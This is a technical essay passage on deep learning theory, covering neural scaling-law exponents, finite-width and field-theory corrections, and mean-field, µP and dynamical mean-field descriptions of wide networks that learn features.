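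The two kinds of scaling can occur together. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) points out that the exponent depends on the data for whichever resource is the bottleneck and is 1 for the others. Averaging over more units therefore gives an exponent of 1 regardless of the task, and the exponents that differ between tasks come from the data.

### Model size and training time

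In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) calculated the loss when both data and model size are limited. In their random-feature model, the hidden layer stays random, and training adjusts only the output weights. The inputs come from a latent space whose spectrum follows a power law up to a finite number of dimensions.

A linear model has at most one mode per input coordinate, so for CIFAR-10 images, which contain 3,072 numbers each, the power law would stop by mode 3,072. Maloney and colleagues found that adding nonlinear features, which are new functions of the input, extends the power law. This lets the error keep falling as the model grows, until either the examples or the features run out and the error levels off. In this model it is therefore best to increase both at the same rate. The power law breaks down if the number of examples or features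 exceeds the dimension of the hidden space. They noted that experiments on language models had not yet shown such a breakdown.

Their model assumes training to completion, whereas Bordelon and colleagues also follow the error over time. Under gradient descent, the unlearned part of mode $k$ shrinks roughly as $e^{-\lambda_k t}$, so at time $t$ the modes beyond about $t^{1/b}$ remain unlearned. The error is the total power in these modes, which scales as $t^{-(a-1)/b}$. With $a = 1.3$ and $b = 1.5$, the exponent is 0.2 for training time, compared with 0.3 for both model size and data.

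This difference affects how best to use a fixed amount of computation, which is proportional to model size times training time. The two sources of error stay balanced if training time grows as $N^b$, or $N^{1.5}$ in the example, so a developer should increase training time faster than model size. The theory also explains why averaging the predictions of several small models is a poor substitute for one large model. Averaging removes random variation between the models, but none of them can resolve the finer modes.

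### When feature learning changes the exponent

Exponents calculated for fixed features were often smaller than those of real networks, which improved faster. The same three authors took this up in a second paper. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, let the features of their model change during training on fresh examples. They call a task hard if $a - 1 < b$, meaning that the initial kernel would need infinitely large weights to represent the target exactly. For hard tasks, feature learning changes the training-time exponent from $(a-1)/b$ to

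$$\frac{2(a-1)}{(a-1)+b}.$$

This exponent is nearly twice as large for the hardest tasks. For easy tasks it stays the same, although learning may still be faster by a constant factor. The exponent for model size does not change in either case.

A rough argument explains why difficulty matters. As the model fits finer modes, its weights grow, which enlarges the kernel and speeds up the learning of the remaining modes. On a hard task the weights have to keep growing, so the speed-up keeps increasing and changes the exponent, whereas on an easy task the growth stops and the speed-up stays constant.

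For $a = 1.3$ and $b = 1.5$, the task is hard, and the formulas give the following:

| Limiting resource | Exponent, fixed features | Increase needed to halve the error | Exponent, learned features | Increase needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.30 | 10 times | 0.30 | 10 times |
| Training time | 0.20 | 32 times | 0.33 | 8 times |
| Computation, best split | 0.12 | 320 times | 0.16 | 80 times |

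The best split also changes. With learned features, training time should grow as $N^{0.9}$ instead of $N^{1.5}$.

Bordelon and colleagues tested these predictions on convolutional networks that classified images and on nonlinear networks that fitted functions on a circle. In many cases, the spectrum of the initial kernel was enough to predict the loss curve of a network that learned features. But the solvable model is a two-layer linear network, in which feature learning only reweights features that were already present. The model shows that a network can learn features without the differences between its units mattering, but it doesn't describe units that take on new roles.

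### Other sources of power laws

The spectral theory competes with several other explanations. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) counted at least three explanations of resolution-limited scaling and called the causes of scaling laws "poorly understood". In 2026, Simon and colleagues still listed predicting scaling laws among the field's open problems.

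Michaud and colleagues (2023) proposed that a network learns many separate skills, some of which are useful far more often than others. Suppose the $k$-th most common skill matters in a share of cases proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the network learns common skills first. After it has learned $n$ skills, the remaining error is about $\sum_{k>n}k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, which is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. According to *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026), later work proved versions of this result for associative memories, for collections of parity problems and for targets generated by a two-layer network, whose neurons play the role of skills.

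To predict an exponent this way, researchers would first have to decide what counts as one skill, then measure how often each skill is needed without relying on the loss curve. They would also need a reliable exponent to compare it with. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) refitted the losses that Michaud and colleagues supplied for six Pythia language models. Allowing for an irreducible loss, the level that no model can get below, changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two. A close match with an exponent fitted without that allowance would therefore be weak evidence.

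Another candidate is superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which causes some interference. Cagnetta and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues (2025) obtained power laws from superposition even when the input features had no power-law structure. A possible explanation is that two random directions in $m$ dimensions have an average squared overlap of $1/m$. If this kind of interference dominates the loss, the loss falls with an exponent of 1 in the layer's width, and we can predict that exponent without any statistic of the data.

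Cagnetta and colleagues themselves start from two statistics of text. The correlation between two tokens (words or pieces of words) falls as $n^{-\beta}$ with the distance $n$ between them. The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous $n$, approaches its limit as $n^{-\gamma}$. With $P$ tokens of training text, the sampling noise in a measured correlation is about $P^{-1/2}$, so correlations stand out from the noise only up to a distance of about $P^{1/(2\beta)}$. If the network quickly learns to use all the context within that distance, its loss above the limit falls as

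$$\big(P^{1/(2\beta)}\big)^{-\gamma} = P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

They measured $\beta$ by counting pairs of tokens and then trained small language models from scratch. For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, $\gamma = 0.325$ and $\beta = 0.88$ give a predicted exponent of $0.185 \pm 0.013$. For Wikipedia articles, the prediction is $0.141 \pm 0.025$. The measured loss curves were consistent with both predictions over most of the range compared. Exponents fitted to those curves agreed with the predictions, within the confidence intervals, when the fit used all 8 Wikipedia points or up to 10 of the 12 TinyStories points. At the predicted exponents, halving the reducible loss would take about 40 times as much data for TinyStories and about 140 times as much for Wikipedia.

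This is the closest match so far between a calculated exponent and one measured in language models that learn features. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ from the losses of trained models, because counting long contexts directly is infeasible, but they did not fit the exponent to the loss curve it predicts. Several architectures gave consistent values of $\gamma$, which supports treating it as a property of the text. The test covers correlations over a few tens of tokens, whereas current models have contexts of more than 100,000. On Wikipedia, the correlations followed two different power laws, and the prediction uses only the one for short distances.

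Barkeshli and colleagues asked whether a power law in the loss requires a power law in the data. They trained small transformers, the architecture behind most language models, to predict the next step of a random walk on a network of about 8,000 points with randomly placed links. Neither the walks nor the links had power-law structure, but the loss still fell as a power law in both dataset size and model size. They then repeated the experiment with increasingly realistic text.

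| Training data for a two-layer transformer | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk on a random graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text generated from word-pair frequencies | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Natural text from the web | 0.50 | 0.41 |

All of these exponents are fits, and no theory predicted them. The closest thing to a prediction is a baseline for the random walk. A learner that only counts transitions would have a data exponent of 1, from sampling noise alone, whereas the transformer's was 0.75. A power law therefore needs no special structure in the data, and a theory has to explain the value of the exponent. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that power laws might develop in the network's internal activations, in which case a spectral explanation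 could still apply. They also warn that the random-graph results depended on careful tuning, and that most of their exponents changed with the range of points they fitted.

### Different internals, the same loss curve

The skill theory and the spectral theory give the same sum for the error that remains after a network has learned $n$ skills or $n$ modes, which is about $\sum_{k>n}k^{-1.3}$ when $a = 1.3$. But the two theories are compatible with very different networks.

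Suppose a network learns each skill in one abrupt step, by forming a dedicated group of units. Once it has 10,000 skills, the next one reduces the remaining error by only about 0.003%. The curve looks smooth because each step is tiny, even though the network is what Weaver would have called organized, with every skill depending on particular units and the connections between them.

A very wide network with fixed features learns each mode gradually. With $b = 1.5$, the unlearned part of a given mode shrinks from 90% to 10% as the data grow about 19-fold. No unit has a special role, and redrawing all of them from the same distribution would have little effect on the average error. This network is disorganized in Weaver's sense, but its loss curve can have the same exponent.

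A correct prediction of the loss is therefore not evidence that a network's internals are disorganized, and finding specialized units doesn't count against the prediction. Premise 4 is that the behavior people want to predict depends on the differences between units. This is false for the loss exponent wherever a theory has calculated it without describing those differences. So far, theories have done this for random-feature models, some networks that learn features, and small language models on two text datasets.

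A network's internals may still affect which exponent it achieves. Cagnetta and colleagues assume fast learning within the usable context, and they expect kernel methods and shallow networks not to meet that condition. On this view, the statistics of the text set the exponent only for networks that can learn suitable representations, and the theory doesn't identify those representations. To find out whether a network learns in discrete steps, researchers would have to split up the total loss, for instance by tracking the error on examples that need one particular skill.

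## Corrections for finite width and effective field theory

Real layers have only hundreds or thousands of units. With the output scale $s = 1/\sqrt n$, finite width $n$ has three effects. The outputs of random networks are not exactly Gaussian, the kernel varies from seed to seed, and the kernel moves during training. All three effects vanish as $n$ goes to infinity, so theorists try to calculate them as a series in powers of $1/n$. If a few terms were enough for realistic networks, a theory could describe feature learning while still treating the units as nearly interchangeable.

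### The first correction

For a Gaussian quantity with mean zero, the average fourth power is exactly three times the square of the variance. Any difference between the two therefore measures a departure from the Gaussian. Halverson (2025), in *Oxford Lectures on Physics for AI*, derives this difference for a network whose units are independent. For one hidden layer with standard Gaussian weights and a single input, his formula reduces to

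$$\mathbb{E}[f^4] - 3\,\big(\mathbb{E}[f^2]\big)^2 = \frac{3}{n}\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\phi(w\cdot x)^2\big).$$

For rectified linear units and an input of length 1, the ratio $\mathbb{E}[f^4]/(\mathbb{E}[f^2])^2$ at width $n$ is $3 + 15/n$, which gives 3.15 at width 100 and 3.015 at width 1,000. For a Gaussian, the ratio is 3.

The variance on the right-hand side makes the outputs non-Gaussian. It also determines how much the finite-width version of the Gaussian-process kernel varies between seeds, because that version is an average of $\phi(w_i\cdot x)^2$ over the units.

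In a deep network, this variation also makes the units of later layers dependent. For rectified linear units with $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and no biases, let $q$ be the average of $2\phi(z_i)^2$ over the $n$ units of the first hidden layer. If the first-layer totals $z_i$ have variance 1, then $q$ has mean 1 and variance $5/n$. The squared responses of any two second-layer units then have a correlation of about $1/n$. For 1,000 units that is only 0.001, but there are so many pairs that the dependence doubles the variance of the same average in the second layer, from $5/n$ to about $10/n$. In the third layer, the variance is about $15/n$.

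### Depth divided by width

Each layer multiplies the average it receives by an independent random factor with mean 1 and variance $5/n$. After $L$ layers, the relative variance is

$$\Big(1+\frac{5}{n}\Big)^{L} - 1 \;\approx\; e^{5L/n} - 1.$$

The variation between seeds therefore depends on depth divided by width, $L/n$, not on width alone. A wide, shallow network with three layers of 2,048 units, like the fully connected ones that Lee and colleagues trained, has a ratio of 0.0015, and its average varies between seeds by about 9% of the mean. A narrow, deep network with 30 layers of 100 units has a ratio of 0.3, and its average varies by about 180% of the mean. In the deep network, most seeds give a value well below the mean, and a few give a much larger one.

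Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the NTK behaves in a similar way. For a random network of rectified linear units with a single input, the mean square of the kernel divided by its squared mean grows as $e^{5L/n}$, up to constant factors. They also calculated how much the kernel changes in the first step of training on one example. Relative to the kernel itself, the average change is proportional to

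$$\frac{L^2}{n\,n_0}\,e^{5L/n},$$

again up to constant factors, where $n_0$ is the number of input coordinates. For CIFAR-10 images, this expression is about 9,000 times larger for the narrow, deep network than for the wide, shallow one.

If depth $L$ and width $n$ grow together, the kernel's relative variance doesn't vanish, so the kernel is not self-averaging even in an infinitely large network. According to *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022), this variance grows exponentially with $L/n$ at the usual initial weight variance for rectified linear units, and faster when the initial weights are larger.

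Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, built a general theory on this ratio. When $L/n$ is close to zero, the infinite-width description is adequate. When $L/n$ is small but not negligible, the first correction should be accurate. When $L/n$ is large, the variation between seeds is too great for a single description to cover them all. In the middle range, they can solve the training equations by keeping the first three derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, while the infinite-width theory keeps only the first. The solution depends on the learning algorithm and includes some feature learning.

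Roberts and Yaida think most practical networks are in this middle range, and *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) also describes small depth-to-width ratios as normal in practice. Hanin and Nica similarly conjectured a regime of "weak feature learning" in which networks are stable enough to train but can still adapt to data. Roberts and Yaida's book is weak evidence for any of this because they checked their formulas numerically but chose not to publish the comparisons.

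### Free and interacting fields

Much of this work uses the language of quantum field theory but involves no quantum effects. A field assigns a value to every point in space, as a network assigns an output to every input. In a free theory, the field is Gaussian and its particles do not interact. Departures from the Gaussian correspond to interactions.

Halverson, Maiti and Stoner (2020), in *Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory*, worked this correspondence out. They wrote the probability of a random network computing the function $f$ as proportional to $e^{-S[f]}$, with

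$$S[f] = \frac12\iint f(x)\,K^{-1}(x,x')\,f(x')\,dx\,dx' + \lambda\int f(x)^4\,dx.$$

The first term alone gives the Gaussian process with kernel $K$. The second is the simplest interaction, and its strength $\lambda$ shrinks as $1/n$. An effective field theory keeps only the terms that matter at the scale of interest. Here, a term in $f^6$ would shrink as $1/n^2$, so they left it out. (The method that justifies dropping such terms, renormalization, may also help to find coarse variables inside trained networks.)

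"Interaction" here refers to the outputs, not necessarily to the units. In an untrained network with one hidden layer, the units are independent at every width, but the theory still needs $\lambda$ because a finite sum of non-Gaussian terms isn't exactly Gaussian. Depth and training make the units dependent, which is a separate source of interactions.

Halverson and colleagues tested the theory on three kinds of network, with widths of 5, 20 and 1,000. For each kind, they generated ten million random networks and estimated $\lambda$ from the average product of four outputs. They then used $\lambda$ to predict the average product of six outputs, which they had not used in the fit. The Gaussian prediction alone was clearly wrong, but adding the $\lambda$ term brought it into close agreement with the measurements. All the networks had one hidden layer and were untrained, so the test shows that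 the theory describes random functions well but doesn't show that it describes learning.

### How the amount of data enters

Aitchison's objection to infinite Bayesian networks was that data can't change their similarities, whereas at finite width it can. A rough calculation shows by how much. The probability that random weights shift a kernel average by $\delta$ falls roughly as $e^{-n\delta^2/2v}$, where $v$ is the variance that one unit contributes. Suppose this shift makes each of $P$ training answers more probable by a factor of $e^{c\delta}$. The most probable shift after seeing the data then maximizes $cP\delta - n\delta^2/2v$, which gives

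$$\delta = \frac{c\,v\,P}{n}.$$

With 45,000 images and a width of 2,048, $P/n$ is about 22, so the shift is small only if $c$ is small.

Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning*, reach a similar conclusion with a more careful derivation. They study networks trained with weight decay and added noise until the weights settle into a Bayesian distribution. The first correction to the average prediction contains a term proportional to $P^2\Delta^3/n$, where $\Delta$ is the error of the infinite-width prediction. Because this term depends on the cube of the error, no fixed kernel can reproduce it, and they interpret it as an initial form of feature learning.

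More data reduces $\Delta$, but usually not fast enough to shrink the correction. If the squared error falls as $P^{-\alpha}$, the correction changes as $P^{2-3\alpha/2}/n$, so at fixed width it shrinks only if $\alpha$ is above $4/3$. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, ten times as much data makes the correction 35 times larger. Widening the network in proportion to $\sqrt P$ would still leave it 11 times larger. For linear networks whose data have a power-law spectrum, Ringel and colleagues found that the correction still grows with $P$, but more slowly.

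They conclude that the series converges poorly unless there are far fewer examples than units, which is rarely true in practice. The first correction may therefore not be enough even when a network's depth-to-width ratio is tiny.

### Letting the data change the kernel

Some theories avoid the series by treating the change in the kernel as large from the start. Ringel and colleagues review an approach that Li and Sompolinsky (2021) introduced for deep linear networks and Pacelli and colleagues (2023) extended to nonlinear ones. In this approach, finite width affects the average prediction only by dividing the kernel by a single number $Q$. Theorists solve for $Q$ and the prediction together, because $Q$ depends on the data and the prediction depends on $Q$.

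In the prediction formula for a Gaussian process, dividing the kernel by $Q$ gives

$$\bar f(x) = k(x)^{\top}(\mathbf{K}+Q\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y.$$

This is the original prediction with a different assumed noise level, and if the noise is zero, $Q$ has no effect. Ringel and colleagues compared the theory with linear networks of width 1,000 with one hidden layer and 50-dimensional inputs, averaging about 30 networks for each point. The theory closely matched the test error and the fraction of the target that the networks had learned. They also cite accurate predictions for nonlinear networks on real data.

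But rescaling doesn't help a network find a hidden direction. In the example with 5,049 equally likely dimensions, all the eigenvalues are the same, and they stay equal when divided by $Q$. So as the task gets harder, the number of examples needed grows as fast as it does for a fixed kernel. The approximation also fails when feature learning is strong, because it assumes that a sum over many inputs is Gaussian.

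A different theory, which Ringel and colleagues credit to Seroussi and colleagues (2023), models the internal representations directly, so the kernel can change in shape as well as size. It can describe networks that need fundamentally fewer examples than a fixed kernel. Ringel and colleagues describe it as accurate when the output scale is $1/n$ and only partly accurate when it is $1/\sqrt n$.

A kernel can change shape without the units specializing. Suppose the hidden weights start with variance 1 in every direction, and training raises the variance along the useful direction $u$ to 25. The network has learned a feature, since its kernel now favors functions of $u\cdot x$. But the weights of all the units still follow the same Gaussian distribution, and replacing each unit with a new draw from it would barely change a wide network's kernel. So premise 3, that feature learning makes the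 differences between units matter, is not true of all feature learning.

### Expanding in training time

Instead of expanding in $1/n$, Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, write the average loss as a power series in training time. This lets them study training in which the weights move a long way. Their model isn't a standard neural network. It approximates a table of numbers with $\nu$ indices, each running from 1 to $p$, by a sum of $H$ components:

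$$f_{i_1\dots i_\nu} = \sum_{k=1}^{H} u^{(1)}_{k,i_1}\cdots u^{(\nu)}_{k,i_\nu}.$$

The components play the role of units. The target is 1 where all the indices are equal and 0 elsewhere.

Each coefficient in the series is a polynomial in $H$, $p$ and the variance of the initial weights. Yarotsky and colleagues calculate it using graphs similar to Feynman diagrams. Each further time derivative joins two graphs, and averaging over the random weights merges some of their nodes. In a very large model, only the graphs with the largest number of free sums matter, and which graphs these are depends on how fast $H$, $p$ and the variance grow relative to one another. Lazy training and mean-field training are then different cases of the same expansion.

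Yarotsky and colleagues can sum the whole series in several cases, and they report very good agreement with experiments. Their fullest solution is for $\nu = 2$ with symmetric components, where the target is the identity matrix. Any $p$ orthonormal vectors reproduce this matrix, so none of the $p$ components has to take a particular role. For $\nu \geq 3$, $p$ components can reproduce the target only if each one handles a different index value. For $\nu = 4$, the explicit nonlinear solution holds only when training runs in reverse and increases the loss. The method can describe large changes in the weights, but they have not used it to solve a case in which the components must handle different index values.

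### Why small corrections don't produce different roles

Suppose a task requires half the units to respond to one direction and half to another. Let $m$ measure each unit's preference between them. At the start, $m$ has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, so its average fourth power is three times its squared variance. After training, half the units have $m$ near $+1$ and half near $-1$, so this ratio falls from 3 to about 1, whatever the width. In an expansion around the initial state, the first correction to the ratio is of order $1/n$, or about 0.001 for 1,000 units, and the next is of order $1/n^2$, or about one in a million. The series could produce a change of 2 only if its coefficients were so large that the first few terms would not approximate the total.

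The starting state can become unstable during training. Each unit behaves like a ball at position $m$ in a landscape of height $\tfrac12 c\,m^2 + \tfrac14 m^4$. While $c$ is positive, the landscape has one valley and the ball stays near $m = 0$. The first approximation ignores the $m^4$ term and gives $m$ a variance proportional to $1/c$, which grows without limit as training lowers $c$ toward zero and is meaningless once $c$ is negative. The landscape then has two valleys, at $m = \pm\sqrt{-c}$, and different units can settle in different valleys. Small corrections to the first approximation cannot describe this, because they assume that $m$ stays near zero.

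More broadly, Ringel and colleagues think that small changes to a theory without feature learning are unlikely to describe feature learning or other qualitatively new behavior. This seems too strong for collective changes in a kernel, because the first correction already includes them, but it seems right for units that take on different roles.

The failure comes from the choice of starting point, not from averaging. A theorist who already knew that the units would form two groups could average within each group and calculate corrections around that state. But the $1/n$ series doesn't determine which groups will form, or when. Those questions are the subject of the statistical mechanics of specialization.

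The same doubt came up in the comments on *Renormalization Redux*, a forum post that proposes using field theory to interpret neural networks. One reader asked whether the approach assumes fairly uniform units, and whether, given chemical measurements from throughout a tiger, it could identify the animal's cells and tissues or only its overall thermodynamics. One of the post's two authors replied that neither of them thinks real AI systems are in the nearly Gaussian regime. The same author suggested, so far only as a proposal, modeling a few specific circuits individually and treating the rest of the network as an averaged background, as physicists do with impurities in a metal.

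The first correction has been more useful for deciding how to scale networks up. Developers often tune settings such as the learning rate on a small network and then transfer them to a large one. Ringel and colleagues explain one recipe for this, which is to choose the scaling so that the first correction no longer depends on width. For networks trained by gradient descent, this means dividing the output by a further $\sqrt n$, which changes $s$ from $1/\sqrt n$ to $1/n$, the scale of the mean-field limit. The recipe has had some practical success even with large data sets, where the series breaks down, and nobody has explained why.

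## Infinitely wide networks that learn features

An infinitely wide network keeps its initial features when the output scale is $s = 1/\sqrt n$. Its features can change if $s = 1/n$ and the learning rate is proportional to $n$. The law of large numbers still simplifies the equations in this case, but the averages are over a population of units that changes during training.

### How every unit comes to move

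In a network with one hidden layer of $n = 10{,}000$ units and $s = 1/n$, the gradient of the output with respect to an output weight $a_i$ is $\phi(w_i\cdot x)/n$, or about 0.0001. Multiplying the learning rate by $n$ cancels the factor of $1/n$. Over a training run that changes the output by about 1, each $a_i$ therefore moves by about 1, as large as its starting value. The hidden weights move by a similar amount.

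Each unit's adjustment changes the output by about $1\times 0.0001$. In a lazy network of this width, each unit changes the output by the same amount, $0.01\times 0.01$, but moves by only one percent.

The random starting output also shrinks to about 0.01, because it is now an average of 10,000 terms with random signs. At infinite width, it is zero for every seed.

### An equation for the population of units

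Several groups independently worked out the theory of this limit in 2018, including Mei, Montanari and Nguyen in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, and Chizat and Bach in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*. All three papers treat the units as interacting particles.

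Let $\theta_i = (a_i, w_i)$ be the weights of unit $i$ and $h(x;\theta_i) = a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x)$ its response, so that $f(x)$ is the average of the $n$ responses. Let the loss be half the squared error, averaged over all inputs. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\mathbb{E}[y^2] + \frac1n\sum_{i}V(\theta_i) + \frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i,j}U(\theta_i,\theta_j),$$

$$V(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[y\,h(x;\theta)\big],\qquad U(\theta,\theta') = \mathbb{E}\big[h(x;\theta)\,h(x;\theta')\big].$$

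$V$ is low for a unit whose response resembles the target, so it pulls units toward useful weights. $U$ is high for two units with similar responses, so it pushes them apart. With very small steps and a learning rate proportional to $n$, gradient descent moves unit $i$ at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = -\nabla V(\theta_i) - \frac1n\sum_{j}\nabla U(\theta_i,\theta_j) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(x))\,\nabla h(x;\theta_i)\big],$$

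where the gradients are with respect to $\theta_i$. The last expression shows that the other units affect unit $i$ only through $f$, which is an average over all of them.

Now let $n$ grow and describe the units by their distribution $\rho_t$ at time $t$. The sum over $j$ becomes an integral over $\rho_t$. Training neither creates nor destroys units, so the number in any small region changes only as units flow in or out:

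$$\partial_t\rho_t = \nabla\cdot\big(\rho_t\,\nabla\Psi(\theta;\rho_t)\big),\qquad \Psi(\theta;\rho) = V(\theta) + \int U(\theta,\theta')\,\rho(d\theta').$$

This is the mean-field equation. The width doesn't appear in it, and the only averaging over units is the step from the sum to the integral.

Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden calculated the error this step introduces. The output of a network of $n$ units differs from the limit by about $1/\sqrt n$ during training, and under certain conditions the difference shrinks to about $1/n$ late in training. When each training step uses a fresh random batch of examples, reaching the smaller error takes batches of about $n^2$ examples, or a million for 1,000 units. In tests on a function from the physics of magnets, with up to 25 input dimensions, the error scaled with width as predicted.

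### Where the equation can get stuck

The output is an average over units, so it is linear in $\rho$. The squared error is convex in the output, so the loss is a convex function of $\rho$. This rules out bad local minima if $\rho$ can change freely, but gradient descent can only change $\rho$ by moving each unit's weights continuously, and a unit may get stuck on the way.

Mei and colleagues built an example of this failure. They trained a network of 800 units to classify points in 320 dimensions from two Gaussian clouds with the same center but different spreads. The units had an unusual response function that first falls and then rises. The network reached a low error from one scale of random starting weights, but stopped at a high error from another scale that differed by a factor of four. The mean-field equation closely matched both runs, so it can predict failed training as well as successful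 training.

Chizat and Bach found conditions that prevent such failures. If the units' responses scale in a simple way with their weights and the starting units are spread widely enough, training reaches the lowest possible loss whenever it converges. Their theorem doesn't give the required width or training time. For training with added noise and a penalty on large weights, Mei and colleagues proved convergence to nearly the lowest loss, but their proof suggests that the training time can grow exponentially with the number of weights per unit.

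### What it takes to solve the equation

For inputs with 100 coordinates, $\rho$ is a function of 101 variables, and a grid with ten values per variable would have $10^{101}$ cells. Simulating a large sample of units instead amounts to training a wide network. Solving the equation is easier than training the network only when the data have some symmetry.

If the data look the same in every direction, $\rho$ depends only on the length of the weight vector. Mei and colleagues solved this one-variable problem for 40-dimensional inputs, and the predicted distribution of lengths closely matched the distribution in a trained network of 800 units.

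In a harder test, the two clouds had different spreads only within a 60-dimensional subspace of a 320-dimensional input, and the network had to learn the subspace. Four numbers were enough to describe each unit: its output weight, a constant offset, and the lengths of the parts of $w_i$ inside and outside the subspace. The solution matched the measured error over time, including long flat stretches. It also matched the average length of the part of $w_i$ inside the subspace, which directly measures feature learning.

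The mathematical guarantees are much weaker than this agreement. Mei and colleagues bound the error of the limit by roughly $e^{CT}\sqrt{D/n}$, where $D$ is the number of weights per unit, $T$ is the training time and $C$ is a constant. With $D = 320$ and $n = 800$, the square root is 0.63, and the exponential factor makes the bound larger still. The evidence that the limit describes networks of moderate width therefore comes mainly from experiments.

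### Three directions in one population

The experiment in which a student network imitates three teacher units shows that an average over $\rho$ can include learned features. Simon and colleagues reproduced it with a student of 200 units and an output scale of $s = \alpha/n$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the student's weight vectors again gathered around the three teacher directions.

Suppose the clustering is complete, so that every unit in group $k$ has a weight vector $w_i = c_i\hat w_k$, where $\hat w_k$ is a teacher direction of length 1 and $c_i$ is positive. Rectified linear units satisfy $\phi(c\,z) = c\,\phi(z)$ for positive $c$, so the student's output is

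$$f(x) = \alpha\sum_{k=1}^{3}\phi(\hat w_k\cdot x)\left(\frac1n\sum_{i\in k}a_i c_i\right).$$

Only the three totals in brackets matter, so a group of 40 units with an average $a_ic_i$ of 5 has the same effect as a group of 100 units with an average of 2.

If each group had a third of the 200 units and we redraw them all from the trained distribution, each group will have about 67 again, give or take 7, so the function changes by roughly 10%. With 20,000 units it would change by roughly 1%, so no particular unit matters in a wide student.

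The teacher's function has creases along three lines, one for each of its units. By contrast, if the units of a very wide network were redrawn from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, they would point in every direction and smooth the creases away. The resulting function would show no trace of the three directions, so the differences in kind between the groups are essential to what this network computes.

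Premise 2 holds that averages over units suffice only where the differences between units do not matter. If it refers to differences in kind, this example refutes it, because the mean-field description consists of averages and still represents three groups with different jobs. The theory also does more than an insurer with separate mortality tables. Insurers choose the age groups in advance, whereas the clusters here come out of the equation and the random starting distribution. (When such groups form is a question for theories of specialization, which use a few summary numbers instead of the whole distribution.)

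The objection that wide-network theory is "mere averaging" therefore fails for two-layer networks with this scaling. Premise 1 still holds, because the theory does average over many exchangeable units.

### Deep networks

Dividing by $n$ at every layer doesn't work in a deep network. If $n$ is 10,000, a unit in the second hidden layer adds up 10,000 inputs with random weights, so its total is about 100, and dividing by $n$ would leave 0.01. After a few more layers the signal would be close to zero.

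The solution is to divide by $\sqrt n$ between hidden layers and by $n$ only at the output. Simon and colleagues credit Geiger and colleagues (2020) and Yang and Hu (2021) with extending the two-layer idea to networks of any depth. The resulting set of rules is the maximal update parameterization, or µP. For the weights between two hidden layers of 10,000 units, the typical sizes are as follows:

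| Quantity | Output divided by $\sqrt n$ | Output divided by $n$, learning rate multiplied by $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output before training | 1 | 0.01 |
| Change in one weight | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Change in one unit's total | 0.01 | 1 |
| Change in the output | 1 | 1 |

Individual weights between hidden layers still move by only about one percent under µP. But each unit sums inputs through 10,000 of these weights, and the weight changes are coordinated, so its total input changes by as much as its original size.

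Yang and Hu considered general scalings in which quantities such as the learning rate vary as a power of the width. According to Simon and colleagues, every scaling under which training neither explodes nor becomes trivial leads to one of two limits. The features are frozen in one, as in the NTK, and evolve in the other, as in µP.

### Dynamical mean-field theory

A deep network needs a different description from $\rho$, because the number of weights into a second-layer unit grows with the width $n$. Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT), which Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) developed for deep networks, tracks the activity of units instead of their weights.

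Let $z_i(x,t)$ be the total that unit $i$ computes for input $x$ at training time $t$. Let $g_i(x,t)$ be its backward signal, which is $n$ times the effect on the output of a small change in that total. The main quantities in the theory are averages over the units of a layer:

$$\Phi(x,x';t,t') = \frac1n\sum_i\phi\big(z_i(x,t)\big)\,\phi\big(z_i(x',t')\big),\qquad G(x,x';t,t') = \frac1n\sum_i g_i(x,t)\,g_i(x',t').$$

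$\Phi$ measures how similarly the layer responds to two inputs, possibly at two different times, and $G$ does the same for the backward signals. To see how they enter, split the weights into their starting values $W_{ij}(0)$ and the changes that gradient descent has made since. With the µP scaling, a unit in the next layer has the total

$$z_i(x,t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_j W_{ij}(0)\,\phi\big(z_j(x,t)\big) + \int_0^t\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[\big(y(x')-f(x',s)\big)\,g_i(x',s)\,\Phi(x,x';t,s)\Big]ds,$$

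where $j$ runs over the layer below, $\Phi$ belongs to that layer and $\mathbb{E}_{x'}$ is an average over the training examples. The first term is random. The second is what the unit has learned, and it depends on the other units only through $\Phi$ and the error.

At infinite width, $\Phi$ and $G$ are the same for every seed, and the units of a layer follow independent random paths with the same distribution. But the network uses each weight both to compute its output and, in reverse, to compute the gradients. The later activity in the first term therefore already depends on the same starting weights, so that term isn't purely Gaussian. DMFT corrects for this with response functions, which measure how a small push to a unit at one time affects it later.

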